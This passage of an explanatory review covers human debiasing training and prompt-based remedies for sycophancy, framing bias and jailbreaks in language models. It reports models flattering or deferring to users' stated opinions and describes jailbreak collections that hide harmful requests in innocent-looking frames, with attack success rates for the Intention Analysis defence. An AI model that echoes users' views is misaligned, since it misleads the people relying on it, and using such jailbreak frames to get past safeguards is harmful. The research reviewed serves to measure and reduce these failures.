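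*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with much larger effects. Participants either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or spent about an hour playing a detective game that exposed them to the same three. Both the video and the game explained the biases and suggested ways to avoid them, such as looking for contrary evidence. The game also showed players how biased their own decisions had been and gave them practice problems. The first experiment included confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and the second included anchoring, but neither included framing.

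The table shows how far bias scores fell after training. Effect sizes, in standard deviations, are in brackets. The follow-up came after two months in the first experiment and three in the second.

| Training | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% (1.68) | 35% (1.11) |
| Video, first experiment | 19% (0.69) | 20% (0.66) |
| Game, second experiment | 32% (1.74) | 24% (1.16) |
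| Video, second experiment | 26% (1.75) | 19% (1.07) |

These effects are not directly comparable with the 0.26 from the meta-analysis because everyone in both experiments received some training, so the figures compare people with their own earlier scores rather than with an untrained group. Taking the test a second time may have raised scores, although Morewedge and colleagues used different versions of it. About a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session didn't complete the follow-up. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were assigned to them at random. The game generally did better.

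The video taught people to recognise biases better than the game did. Immediately after training in the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of identifying the biases and telling them apart, while players scored 59. In the second experiment, the scores were 74 and 63. Yet the players showed less bias in their own answers. Being able to name a bias is evidently different from avoiding it, and the game's personal feedback may have helped for much the same reason as Sagarin's demonstration. One of the biases in the first experiment was the belief that one is less biased than other people, and the game reduced it by 0.98 standard deviations.

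### Using the training elsewhere

Training is of limited use if it only helps with problems like those in the lessons. Morewedge and colleagues tested players on six forms of confirmation bias, three of which the game had covered. Two months later, bias on the other three was still 0.65 standard deviations lower than before training. This is good evidence that the training carried over to other tasks, but the players knew they were taking a follow-up test from the same researchers.

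Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that reminder. They offered the game to business students in Paris, who later solved a case in an ordinary class with no sign that it was connected to the game. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a possible engine failure. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The races with engine failures, taken alone, showed no clear link between failure and temperature. Adding the races without failures showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold, so the team should withdraw.

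Some students played the game before the class and others played it afterwards. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones, a difference of 13 percentage points or a relative reduction of about 19%. The paper's abstract gives 29%, which doesn't match these shares. The students had chosen their own training dates, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier, and the trained group did score somewhat higher on a reflection test. The difference remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and when they compared only students who played within a day or so of the class. The effect showed no clear sign of fading after six or seven weeks.

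Still, withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, so the game could have made them more hesitant without improving their judgement of the evidence. Sellier and colleagues' analysis of the students' written arguments suggests that trained students searched less one-sidedly for support. Adding a case in which the evidence favoured racing would have made the test stronger, because students who had only become more cautious would have got it wrong.

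## Turning a user's claim into a question

People usually need an exercise or a lesson to look past the description they are given, but a developer can change the description a language model receives before it answers. Researchers have tried this on sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to believe or want to hear. Someone who writes "I'm convinced that early risers are healthier" raises the same issue as someone who asks "Are early risers healthier?", but also tells the model what they believe. If that sways the model, turning the claim into a question should help.

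### Forty questions in eleven versions

*Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The study used 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people disagree, about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. GPT-5 wrote ten statements to match each question. For example, a question about whether pineapple is acceptable on pizza in Italian cuisine became a plain statement that it is, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). The beliefs and convictions also had third-person versions ("The user believes that..."), and every statement had a negative version. Together, the questions and statements made 440 prompts.

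Dubois and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every answer from 0 to 3 for each of five signs of sycophancy: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, tailoring the answer to the user's preferences and seeking approval. The total could range from 0 to 15, but no answer scored above 11 and the median was 1.

Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a short summary of the study, reports that answers to statements scored higher by 24 percentage points of the grading scale, which would be about 3.6 points out of 15. The median for statements was only 1, so their average can be that high only if some answers were very sycophantic and many were hardly sycophantic. Among statements, scores were lowest for plain ones, higher for beliefs and highest for convictions. Scores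 were also higher for first-person statements than for third-person ones.

The scores are rough. The choice of grader affected them much more than the topic did, and both graders marked some of their own answers. The comparison between questions and statements is more trustworthy because the same two graders marked both.

### Comparing the remedies

Users will keep making statements, so Dubois and colleagues tried converting those statements into questions. In one version, they told the model to begin its answer by rephrasing the user's message as a question, and then to answer that question. In another, a separate model wrote the question and passed it to the model that answered. For comparison, they also told a model to repeat the message unchanged and respond "without being sycophantic". They tested the conversions on 176 of the prompts.

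They report the results as coefficients from an ordered logistic regression, which are not points on the 15-point scale. For any score k, the regression assumes that

log-odds of scoring above k = η − τₖ

where τₖ is a fixed threshold for that score and η adds up the effects of the remedy, the topic, the answering model and the grader. A higher coefficient means more sycophancy. The effects of the different conditions sum to zero, so a negative coefficient means less sycophancy than average. It doesn't mean that the model argued against the user.

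Exponentiating the difference between two coefficients gives a ratio of odds. Going from no remedy to a separate model lowers the coefficient by 1.68, and e^1.68 is about 5.4, so the odds of exceeding any given score fall to roughly a fifth. The last column of the table shows how many answers would exceed a score with each remedy if half would exceed it without one.

| Treatment of the statement | Coefficient | Odds of exceeding a given score, relative to no remedy | Share exceeding a score that half exceed without a remedy |
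|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | 1.00 | 50% |
| "Don't be sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Same model converts it to a question | 0.16 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Separate model converts it to a question | −0.55 | 0.19 | 16% |

Both conversions worked better than the direct instruction, which, like warning people about a bias, had a limited effect. Prompts originally phrased as questions still scored lowest.

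But the instruction was only a few words long, and a better one might have done as well as the conversions. In longer conversations, *FIGS* (2026) tested a much more detailed system prompt, with rules about holding a position under pressure and drawing proportionate conclusions. The prompt cut the rate of sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A stricter prompt cut it further, but with that prompt the four models tested withheld validation that the user's situation warranted in 8.2% to 41.8% of cases. Nobody seems to have compared instructions this detailed with converting claims into questions.

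Dubois and colleagues also tried having the model change "I believe" to "the user believes". This reduced sycophancy less than turning the statement into a question, and no more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. This makes sense, because the new sentence still attributes the opinion to the user. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) tested a related remedy on models whose answers a user had challenged. Asking the model to evaluate the matter as though it concerned a third party worked less well than having it reason step by step.

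### Does the original statement have to go?

The ordering in the table is what we would expect if replacing the user's statement with a question protects better than appending the question to it. When the same model converts the statement and then answers, the original statement stays in its context. If a separate model does the conversion, the answering model receives only the question.

But the two setups differ in other ways. A model that converts and answers in one response has to follow several instructions at once, while a model that receives a finished question only has to answer it. A separate model may also write better questions. Dubois and colleagues give ten examples of conversion. Five start from negative statements, and three of those keep the negative, as in "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?", which still hints at the user's view. If a separate model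 made fewer of these mistakes, it would have an advantage unrelated to hiding the original statement.

These slips may not matter much. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) compared several ways of nudging a model towards an answer and found that leading questions such as "Isn't it probably A?" were generally the weakest. Still, the comparison needs an experiment in which a separate model writes the question and the answering model receives it with or without the original statement. Dubois and colleagues did not run one.

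### System 2 Attention

An earlier study, *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023), came closer to that experiment. It used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open Meta model that is now several generations old. The name refers to the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

The model received 200 trivia prompts, each with an opinion from an imaginary user. The user suggested the correct answer, suggested a wrong one or doubted the correct one, but always said they were really not sure. The model first extracted the question and any useful context, leaving out the opinion. It then answered from this extract alone, with an instruction to be unbiased. GPT-4 marked the answers against the correct ones.

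| Text from which the model answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the opinion | 62.8% |
| Question with the opinion, and an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7% |
| Question with the opinion, and the rewritten version | 74.5% |
| Rewritten version alone | 80.3% |
| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0% |

The opinions lowered the model's accuracy by 19.2 percentage points. Replacing the prompt with the rewritten version recovered 17.5 points, while appending the rewritten version recovered 11.7. This is better evidence for replacing the prompt than the AISI result is, because the same model did the rewriting both times. The opinion still had some effect in the appended version, although that version labelled the original as possibly biased.

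The comparison is imperfect because only the replacing version included an instruction to answer in an unbiased way. But Weston and Sukhbaatar also tried replacing without that instruction, and accuracy was only slightly lower. A bigger worry is that, with 200 prompts, chance could account for much of a 5.8-point difference.

In a second task, the model commented on a written argument that the user claimed to like, dislike, have written or not have written. GPT-4 rated how neutral the comments were, with 5 the most neutral. The average was 2.23 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it and 3.82 after rewriting. Rewriting the prompt therefore led to more neutral comments than leaving out the remark, and Weston and Sukhbaatar think this may be because it also removed slanted language from the argument itself. That could be useful if the user wants a neutral summary, but a model judging the argument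 should probably be given the original wording. The rating also treats all strong praise or criticism as a lack of objectivity, even when the argument deserves it.

### When the model can still read the opinion

A model that can see which side of a dispute the user is on may remain somewhat sycophantic even after it is shown the verdict of a copy that can't. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave models disputes in which one side belonged to the user. They gave a copy of each model the same dispute with "my side" and "their side" changed to labels such as "Person D's side", then showed the copy's verdict to the original model. A Qwen model agreed with its copy in 85% of cases, and a GPT model did in 79%. This left much less sycophancy than simpler instructions did, but didn't eliminate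 it.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer available and still favoured the user. That is possible, but the original wording could also have influenced the models without anything like a decision to flatter. Letting a model decide when to consult its blinded copy worked badly, because the models rarely did so unprompted and often gave the copy too little information when they did.

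*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the lasting influence of a user's opinion. Language models process text in a series of layers. On factual questions, information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and then biased the retrieval. An opinion left in the prompt might therefore affect which answer the model retrieves in the first place.

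Still, some appending methods do well. Bhalla and Gligorić left the user's opinion in place but gave the model ten worked examples of a five-step routine. The model notes what the user suggests, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, says what it would answer if it ignored the user, and then decides. They measured sycophancy as

S = log₁₀ [P(yes, when nudged towards yes) / P(yes, when nudged away from yes)]

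so a score of 0 means the nudge made no difference and a score of 1 means the model said yes ten times as often when nudged towards it. The routine brought S close to zero in most of the six models. Gemma 3 kept a score of 0.37 when the user sounded certain, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became more inclined to go against the user. A short instruction not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. So replacing isn't the only way to get a large improvement, but appending may require much more than a restatement.

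### Losing correct hints

Removing a user's opinion also removes any useful information in it. In the trivia test, the model did better when a user suggested the right answer than when the user gave no opinion. Rewriting the prompt removed this advantage.

In Weston and Sukhbaatar's tests, a model that saw the user's opinion and was told to be unbiased got 92% right when the user's suggestion was correct and 38% when it was wrong. Without any opinion, it got 82% right. At those rates, keeping the opinion would improve accuracy only if users' suggestions were right more than about 81% of the time. Many users are probably that reliable on subjects they know well, but fewer would be on the subjects they most need help with. Newer models may also make better use of tentative suggestions, which would lower the 81% threshold.

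Telling a model to resist the user has a similar drawback. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave recent GPT and Claude models instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models became less likely to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and search tools, as well as from users. The drop in acceptance of users' claims was closely correlated with the drop for reliable sources (0.87).

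A more selective rewrite could in principle delete "I believe" and keep the textbook reference, but neither Dubois and colleagues nor Weston and Sukhbaatar tested how well a model can tell the two apart. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user means, particularly in medical and mental health conversations.

### What makes a question neutral

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the AISI conversion experiment, but later studies help explain what a conversion needs to do. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and required yes-or-no answers, so no model was needed to grade them. However, a "no" could mean either disagreement or a refusal to choose.

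In one prompt, the user asked whether Luna was the better name. In another, the user said they had settled on Luna before asking the same question. The models answered yes 24 percentage points more often when the user had stated this preference, and the increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models. (The AISI study also found a 24-point gap, but on a different scale.) Both prompts ended with a question, so asking a question doesn't protect a model when the prompt still reveals what the user wants. Converting a claim into a question probably works mainly by removing the user's opinion, so converting one sentence but leaving "I've settled on Luna" in the next might achieve very little.

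The wording of the question also matters. When Parikh's prompts mentioned only one option and asked whether it was the better choice, the models said yes 48% of the time. That rate fell to 31% when the prompts listed both options, and rose to 71% when the question was "Should I go with Luna?" None of these questions states a preference, but a model turning a claim into a question has to pick one of them, and its choice could change the rate by as much as 40 percentage points.

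Parikh's results also complicate the finding that certainty encourages sycophancy. Adding "maybe?" to a claim drew more agreement than adding "right?" in 103 of the 106 models, by 27 points on average. Some of this gap is reasonable, because it's easier to agree that Luna might be the better name than that it is. But many recent models also agreed less with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with that wording, but 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled on the name. A test that used only "right?" would miss that increase and make the model look resistant to users' preferences.

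In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse of the AISI ordering on questions about images, all of which had correct answers. Averaged over five models, the model adopted a wrong answer about 58% of the time when the user simply asserted it, and about 24% of the time when the user expressed conviction. Perhaps models treat a bare assertion as information about the image, but treat "I'm convinced" as a sign of opinion. The AISI questions had no correct answers, so a plain statement could not mislead a model in the same way. Bhalla and Gligorić also used questions without agreed answers, and they found that sycophancy generally rose with the user's certainty.

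### Lower scores and better answers

Turning a claim into a question can lower the AISI score without changing the advice. The graders looked for excessive agreement with the user's view, but a question expresses no view. Suppose a model replies to "Shorter hospital stays improve recovery" by listing the benefits of going home early. A grader may see that as uncritical agreement. If the model gives much the same list in reply to "Do shorter hospital stays improve recovery?", the score should be lower.

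Researchers could test whether the advice itself improved by comparing a model's conclusions when the user says that shorter stays help with its conclusions when the user says they don't. If the conclusions differed less after the claims were converted into questions, that would show that the user's opinion had lost influence. The AISI prompts already included both versions of every claim, so this analysis would take fairly little work.

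The AISI study could not measure accuracy either, because its questions were debatable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show why that matters in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They gave three Chinese models 12,165 factual questions, each with a user's wrong belief added. Instructions to judge independently raised accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points in Qwen, but did not raise it in DeepSeek or Doubao. Sometimes the instructions only changed a correct answer to "uncertain". Turning a claim into a question could have the same effect, and the AISI graders would probably have counted a vague answer as an improvement. The trivia results are more reassuring because the rewritten prompts produced more correct answers.

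The AISI prompts were also artificial single messages. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that models often become more sycophantic when they have a long history with the user. Turning the latest message into a question would not remove any opinions from earlier in the conversation.

Neither the AISI study nor System 2 Attention included harmful requests, so neither gives an attack success rate or an over-refusal rate. Their remedies are also hard to apply to such requests. A user's opinion about hospital stays can be separated from the question of whether short stays help, but someone who asks a model to write a threatening letter isn't making a claim. Turning the request into "Is it acceptable to write a threatening letter?" would change the task, as it did with the research misconduct requests.

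## Restating a prompt in the opposite wording

Turning a claim into a question can remove the user's opinion, but the wording of the question may still favour one answer. Someone who asks which of two people behaved irrationally may get a different guess from someone who asks which behaved reasonably, even with no evidence about either. One remedy is to reverse the wording and have the model consider both versions. Few studies have tested this directly in people, but a detailed study has tested it in language models.

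### How DeFrame works

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, built their test around social stereotypes. In one of their examples, only Barbara and Richard stay behind after a party. A small Qwen model picked Richard when asked who had acted calmly and reasonably, but chose "undetermined", the right answer to both questions, when asked who had acted irrationally.

DeFrame has the same model take four steps:

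1. Answer the prompt as usual.
2. Rewrite the prompt, replacing its evaluative phrase with the opposite and changing nothing else.
3. Read both versions and write a short guideline for answering them consistently and without bias.
4. Check the first answer against the guideline and revise it if necessary.

This is a form of appending, because the original question is still in the model's context during the revision. The opposite wording affects the final answer only through the guideline.

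Lim and colleagues measure the effect of wording as

framing disparity = bias score under positive wording − bias score under negative wording

This measure is a framing gap calculated from bias scores instead of refusal rates, so a value near zero doesn't by itself mean the model is fair. The researchers used three benchmarks and added reversed versions of the questions to the second and third.

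| Benchmark | Task | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions about two people, without enough information to choose between them | Percentage of answers that follow a stereotype, minus the percentage that go against it |
| DoNotAnswer-Framed | Open questions that take a stereotype for granted | Percentage of answers that another model labels harmful |
| 70Decisions-Framed | Yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve an insurance claim | Difference between a group and the majority group in the log-odds of a favourable decision |

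The eight models came from the open Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They had 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Without any remedy, bias on BBQ was about twice as large under negative wording as under positive wording. On DoNotAnswer-Framed, all eight models instead gave more harmful answers to positive wording. Lim and colleagues think models are less likely to recognise a stereotype when it sounds like praise, as in a question about why men are always so logical. Even a model as large as Llama-3.3-70B, tested without DeFrame, had a gap of 40 points on BBQ's disability questions.

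### Less bias with the same gap

On BBQ, DeFrame cut average bias by 93% and the gap between wordings by 92%. The other debiasing prompts that Lim and colleagues tried also reduced the gap on BBQ, but by less. On the other two benchmarks, they often lowered bias without reducing the gap much. The table shows results for a few of the methods on DoNotAnswer-Framed, averaged across the eight models.

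| Method | Calls to the model | Harmful answers | Gap between wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 3.9% | 2.8 |
| Instruction against bias | 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| Answer, then revise for fairness | 2 | 2.9% | 3.3 |
| Answer, reason about it, then revise | 3 | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| DeFrame | 4 | 2.0% | 1.1 |

The instruction against bias removed almost a third of the harmful answers and left the gap nearly unchanged. DeFrame did best on both measures, but the three-call method came close without using the opposite wording. The gap also inevitably narrows somewhat when harmful answers become rare. If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time on average, its rates under the two wordings can't differ by more than 4 points.

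The evidence from 70Decisions-Framed is weaker. For decisions about women compared with men, DeFrame reduced the average gap from 0.17 to 0.07, but most of the reduction came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Among the other seven models, the average fell only from 0.08 to 0.07, and the gap grew in three of them.

Reversing a question can also change its substance. In one published pair, the original asks whether a military base should grant a mechanic security clearance, given his "good character references", and the reversed version asks whether the base should deny it, given his "poor character references". A sensible model should answer these differently. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed questions for this benchmark, and people inspected them. In DeFrame, a much smaller model rewrites the questions and nobody checks them, so such mistakes are presumably more common.

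### What the opposite wording adds

Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time in four of the models to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on BBQ's gender questions. The scores for each wording in the last three rows are calculated from the average and the gap.

| Steps | Positive wording | Negative wording | Average bias | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
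| Answer only | 2.8 | 6.7 | 4.77 | 3.90 |
| Answer, then revise | −2.3 | 2.8 | 0.26 | 5.08 |
| Guideline from the original question, then revise | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.34 | 2.75 |
| Guideline from both wordings, then revise | −0.9 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 2.54 |

Revision alone made the model more sensitive to wording, even though the average bias fell by 95%. The average fell because the model now leaned against the stereotype under positive wording and towards it under negative wording, and the two roughly cancelled out. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with accuracy in *FramingQA*, where models could do well on each wording of a question separately and still rarely get every wording of the same question right.

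For gender, the opposite wording hardly helped, because the guideline had already brought the gap down to 2.75. For disability, it reduced the gap from 3.43 to 0.17. Averaged over the four models and three BBQ categories, the gap was 11.0 points with no remedy, 3.3 with revision, 1.8 with a guideline as well, and 0.9 when the opposite wording was added. The opposite wording therefore halved the gap that was left after revision and the guideline, which together had removed more than four fifths of the original gap.

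This last improvement is small but consistent. The gap shrank in all 12 of these comparisons, and in all four models on DoNotAnswer-Framed. The improvement may not be entirely due to the opposite wording, because the final version of the guideline prompt also included an instruction to answer the two questions consistently. The earlier version had only one question, so it couldn't include this instruction.

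### When "unknown" is always right

DeFrame's results on BBQ could partly reflect something like a threshold shift, with the model giving "unknown" as its answer more readily. Lim and colleagues used only the questions that lack enough information to answer, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score perfectly. They also counted refusals as "unknown", and the guideline prompt recommends "unknown" as the safe answer when evidence is insufficient.

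BBQ also has versions of its questions that contain the answer. Including them would have shown whether DeFrame makes models say "unknown" when they shouldn't, just as harmless requests show whether a model refuses too often. Both versions of the guideline prompt contained the recommendation, so it can't easily explain the benefit of the opposite wording, but it could explain much of the effect of the guideline itself.

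The experiment also didn't include an attacker. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial prompts might get around the method. It is also hard to see how it would apply to many jailbreaks, because a role-play or a claim to be a nurse, unlike the word "rational", has no opposite that would leave the request unchanged. Four calls per question would also be expensive for a popular chatbot.

### Supplying the other figure

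Probabilities are easier to restate in the opposite wording than stereotypes, because a 60% chance of success is a 40% chance of failure. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law. The models recommended for or against an action, or said they were uncertain. Stating the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the recommendation in 32% of cases. The models almost never switched from yes to no, but usually moved into or out of uncertainty, which a test counting only reversals would miss.

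They then compared two remedies on 32 scenarios and three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ordinary conversational prompts, the models' advice differed between the wordings 34.2% of the time. Telling the model to identify both probabilities and base its advice on them reduced this to 22.8%, while stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 6.7%. Repeating an identical prompt changed the advice 7.1% of the time, so stating both probabilities left no more disagreement than random variation would produce.

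Two prompts that each state both figures are almost identical, so it isn't very surprising that their answers agree. That agreement doesn't show that the advice is good. But supplying the missing description clearly worked better than asking the model to supply it, and a program could do the subtraction before the model sees the question.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, had less success with background information that included both wordings. The models chose between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios built like the disease problem. Without the information, they chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. This gap was smaller in all six models after they read two short cards about the options, but with four cards, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from its original 60 points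 to 66.

Even the reductions are hard to interpret, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. The models already chose the sure option most of the time under the gain wording, so anything that pushed them towards it would mainly change their choices under the loss wording and narrow the gap between the two. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that this could happen without the models becoming less sensitive to the frame.

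### Reasoning through a comparison

A model may not need the opposite wording if it can work out the answer itself. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested this in *More or Less Wrong* with 300 arithmetic problems. Each described two people's spending, time or another quantity, and the model had to classify the second person's total as less than, more than or equal to the first's. They put "less", "more" or "equal" into questions or remarks around the problem without changing the numbers.

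They measured errors in each direction. The error rate for "less" is the share of problems with a different correct answer that the model answered with "less". When GPT-4o-mini had to answer in one word, this rate was 27% when the prompt ended with a neutral question, 98% when it ended with a remark containing "less", and 4% when the remark contained "more".

Letting models reason step by step in ordinary prose brought most of these error rates below 30% across the six models tested. Reasoning in a fixed format, with one field for the explanation and another for the answer, worked less well. Shafiei and colleagues found that models using this format often did the arithmetic correctly but expressed the result using the word in the prompt. For example, if the second person spent more, a model might correctly conclude that the first person spent less, then enter "less" as its answer.

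The format may not be the only reason for this difference. A second model read each free-form response and labelled how the second person's total compared with the first's, so it could convert "the first person spent less" back into "more". In the fixed format, the original model had to choose the label itself. Using the second model to label both kinds of reasoning would show how much of the advantage came from this extra step.

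Reasoning might help less when there is nothing to calculate. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on gambles for money and found that gain and loss wording affected conversational models but had little effect on those trained for mathematical reasoning, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet in the 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and law, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice with the wording about a third of the time. A model can compute a gamble's average payoff, but whether someone should accept a risky treatment also depends on what they value.

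In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a voting puzzle. Anyone who chose option A would survive, while those who chose B would die unless about half of all people also chose B. One wording emphasised individual survival and the other emphasised that everyone could survive. The models chose B 4% of the time under the first wording and 69% under the second. The gap was 76 percentage points in responses without visible reasoning and 25 points in responses with it. The two sets of responses came from different models, so reasoning may not have caused the smaller gap, but the framing effect was substantial in both.

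### Recognising a famous experiment

The training data of language models probably includes many descriptions of the disease problem and of how people usually answer it. A model that shows the usual framing effect might be responding to the wording or reproducing a well-known result.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate these explanations using gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each prompt gave the model either the textbook problem or an invented one with the same structure. In half the trials, the prompt also named the psychological effect under study. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose the sure option under the gain wording.

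| Problem | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 2 | 62 |
| Invented problem | 2 | 79 |

The framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Recall of the textbook figures can't fully explain this, since the effect was larger on the invented problem. The model may have learned what participants in a framing experiment are supposed to do and acted accordingly. Bose could have tested this by naming a different experiment in some trials, but left that for later work.

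When the experiment had no name, the model chose the sure option almost every time, which left little room for a framing effect. But when Bose also told the model to be sceptical and independent-minded, it chose the sure option only about half the time, and the gap on the textbook problem was still just 4 points. The evidence is narrow, covering one model and one problem of each kind.

Other models show framing effects even without the label. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, all six showed large effects without it, including in scenarios about storms and wildfires, though those scenarios kept the disease problem's familiar numbers. Familiarity may also have affected how well the information cards worked. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with the cards came from one scenario, a disease outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". The explicit mention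 of deaths could also explain this.

Restating the disease problem could reduce the framing effect just by making the problem harder for the model to recognise. The same method might do nothing for an unfamiliar question, so researchers also need to test it on invented problems with different numbers.

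## Asking a model to name the intention behind a request

A role-play or a user's claim to be a nurse has no opposite wording, but a developer can still tell the model to work out and state what the user is trying to get before answering. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) built a jailbreak defence on this idea in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*. They argue that many jailbreaks hide a harmful question inside an elaborate, innocent-looking setting, which draws the model's attention away from the question.

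### How Intention Analysis works

The method requires no training and uses the same model throughout:

1. The model reads the user's message together with an instruction to identify its "essential intention", with a focus on safety, ethics and legality. It must begin with a set phrase, "The essential intention of the query is", and must not answer the request yet.
2. The model reads a second instruction, which tells it to answer the original message with that intention in mind and to keep strictly to its own safety rules.

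Asking for the intention is a form of appending, but it goes further than restating the request because the first instruction tells the model what to look for. If a user asks how to open a front door without the key, a model given a neutral instruction might write that the user wants to get indoors. If the instruction mentions legality, the model is more likely to consider burglary.

Sometimes the model decides whether to refuse during the first stage. In three of the published examples, Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023, named a harmful intention and immediately refused. In the second stage, it only had to repeat a refusal already in the conversation.

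### Results on older models

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, now several generations old, on five collections of jailbreaks. DAN had 1,560 prompts based on jailbreaks that people had shared online, and SAP200 had 1,600 partly machine-written prompts. Of the other three, one used a fixed fictional frame and two came from methods that search for effective prompts automatically.

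They compared Intention Analysis with several other defences, including Self-Reminder, a standing instruction to behave responsibly and avoid harmful content. Self-Reminder doesn't ask the model to restate anything. The table gives average attack success rates, with Self-Reminder's averages calculated from the results for each model.

| Models | No defence | Safety reminder | Intention Analysis |
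|---|---|---|---|
| Five weakly protected models | 72.7% | 35.3% | 3.79% |
| Three better protected models | 13.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

In the better protected models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5), the reminder alone stopped nearly all the attacks, so naming the intention could add little. The same was true of DeepSeek-67B in the weaker group, where attack success was 5.4% with the reminder and 3.7% with Intention Analysis. The large advantage of Intention Analysis over the reminder comes from the other four models, especially the two Vicuna models and MPT-30B. About half of the attacks on those three still succeeded with the reminder.

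The scoring probably makes Intention Analysis look somewhat more effective than it is. For every collection except DAN, a program counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained any phrase from a list, which includes "I'm sorry" but also single words such as "illegal" and "unethical". An answer that gave harmful instructions and added that they were illegal would therefore count as safe. A model that has just had to consider ethics and legality seems particularly likely to add such a warning.

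This can't explain most of the improvement, though. On DAN, GPT-3.5 rated how harmful each answer was, and its ratings matched human annotators' about 96% of the time in a sample. The average attack success rate on DAN for the five weaker models fell from 49.2% to 3.8%.

### Three possible explanations

Naming the intention may help a model recognise a harmful request underneath its frame, as the method is meant to do. But the two instructions also mention safety twice, which might have made the model more cautious whatever it wrote about the intention. The extra turn of conversation may also weaken the frame's influence by separating the framed prompt from the answer, even if the text in between is meaningless.

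If naming the intention works by helping the model recognize harmful intent, it should help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it works because of the safety wording, we should expect it mainly to make the model more likely to refuse both kinds, and a developer could probably get much of the benefit from a good reminder. If it works by adding distance, almost any intermediate task might have the same effect.

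### Recognising the request

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the stated intention is useless. On a sample of DAN prompts, they replaced the model's statements with a placeholder, "[secret]", or with random tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The attack success rate rose as they replaced more of the statements, so the content mattered. But the rate stayed below 10% even when they replaced all of them, far lower than with no defence.

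They attribute this to the format of the conversation. Earlier research found that models learning from examples in a prompt do almost as well when the examples have random labels, provided the layout stays the same. The format may be part of the explanation, but both safety instructions also remained in place, so the test can't separate the effect of the format from that of the safety wording.

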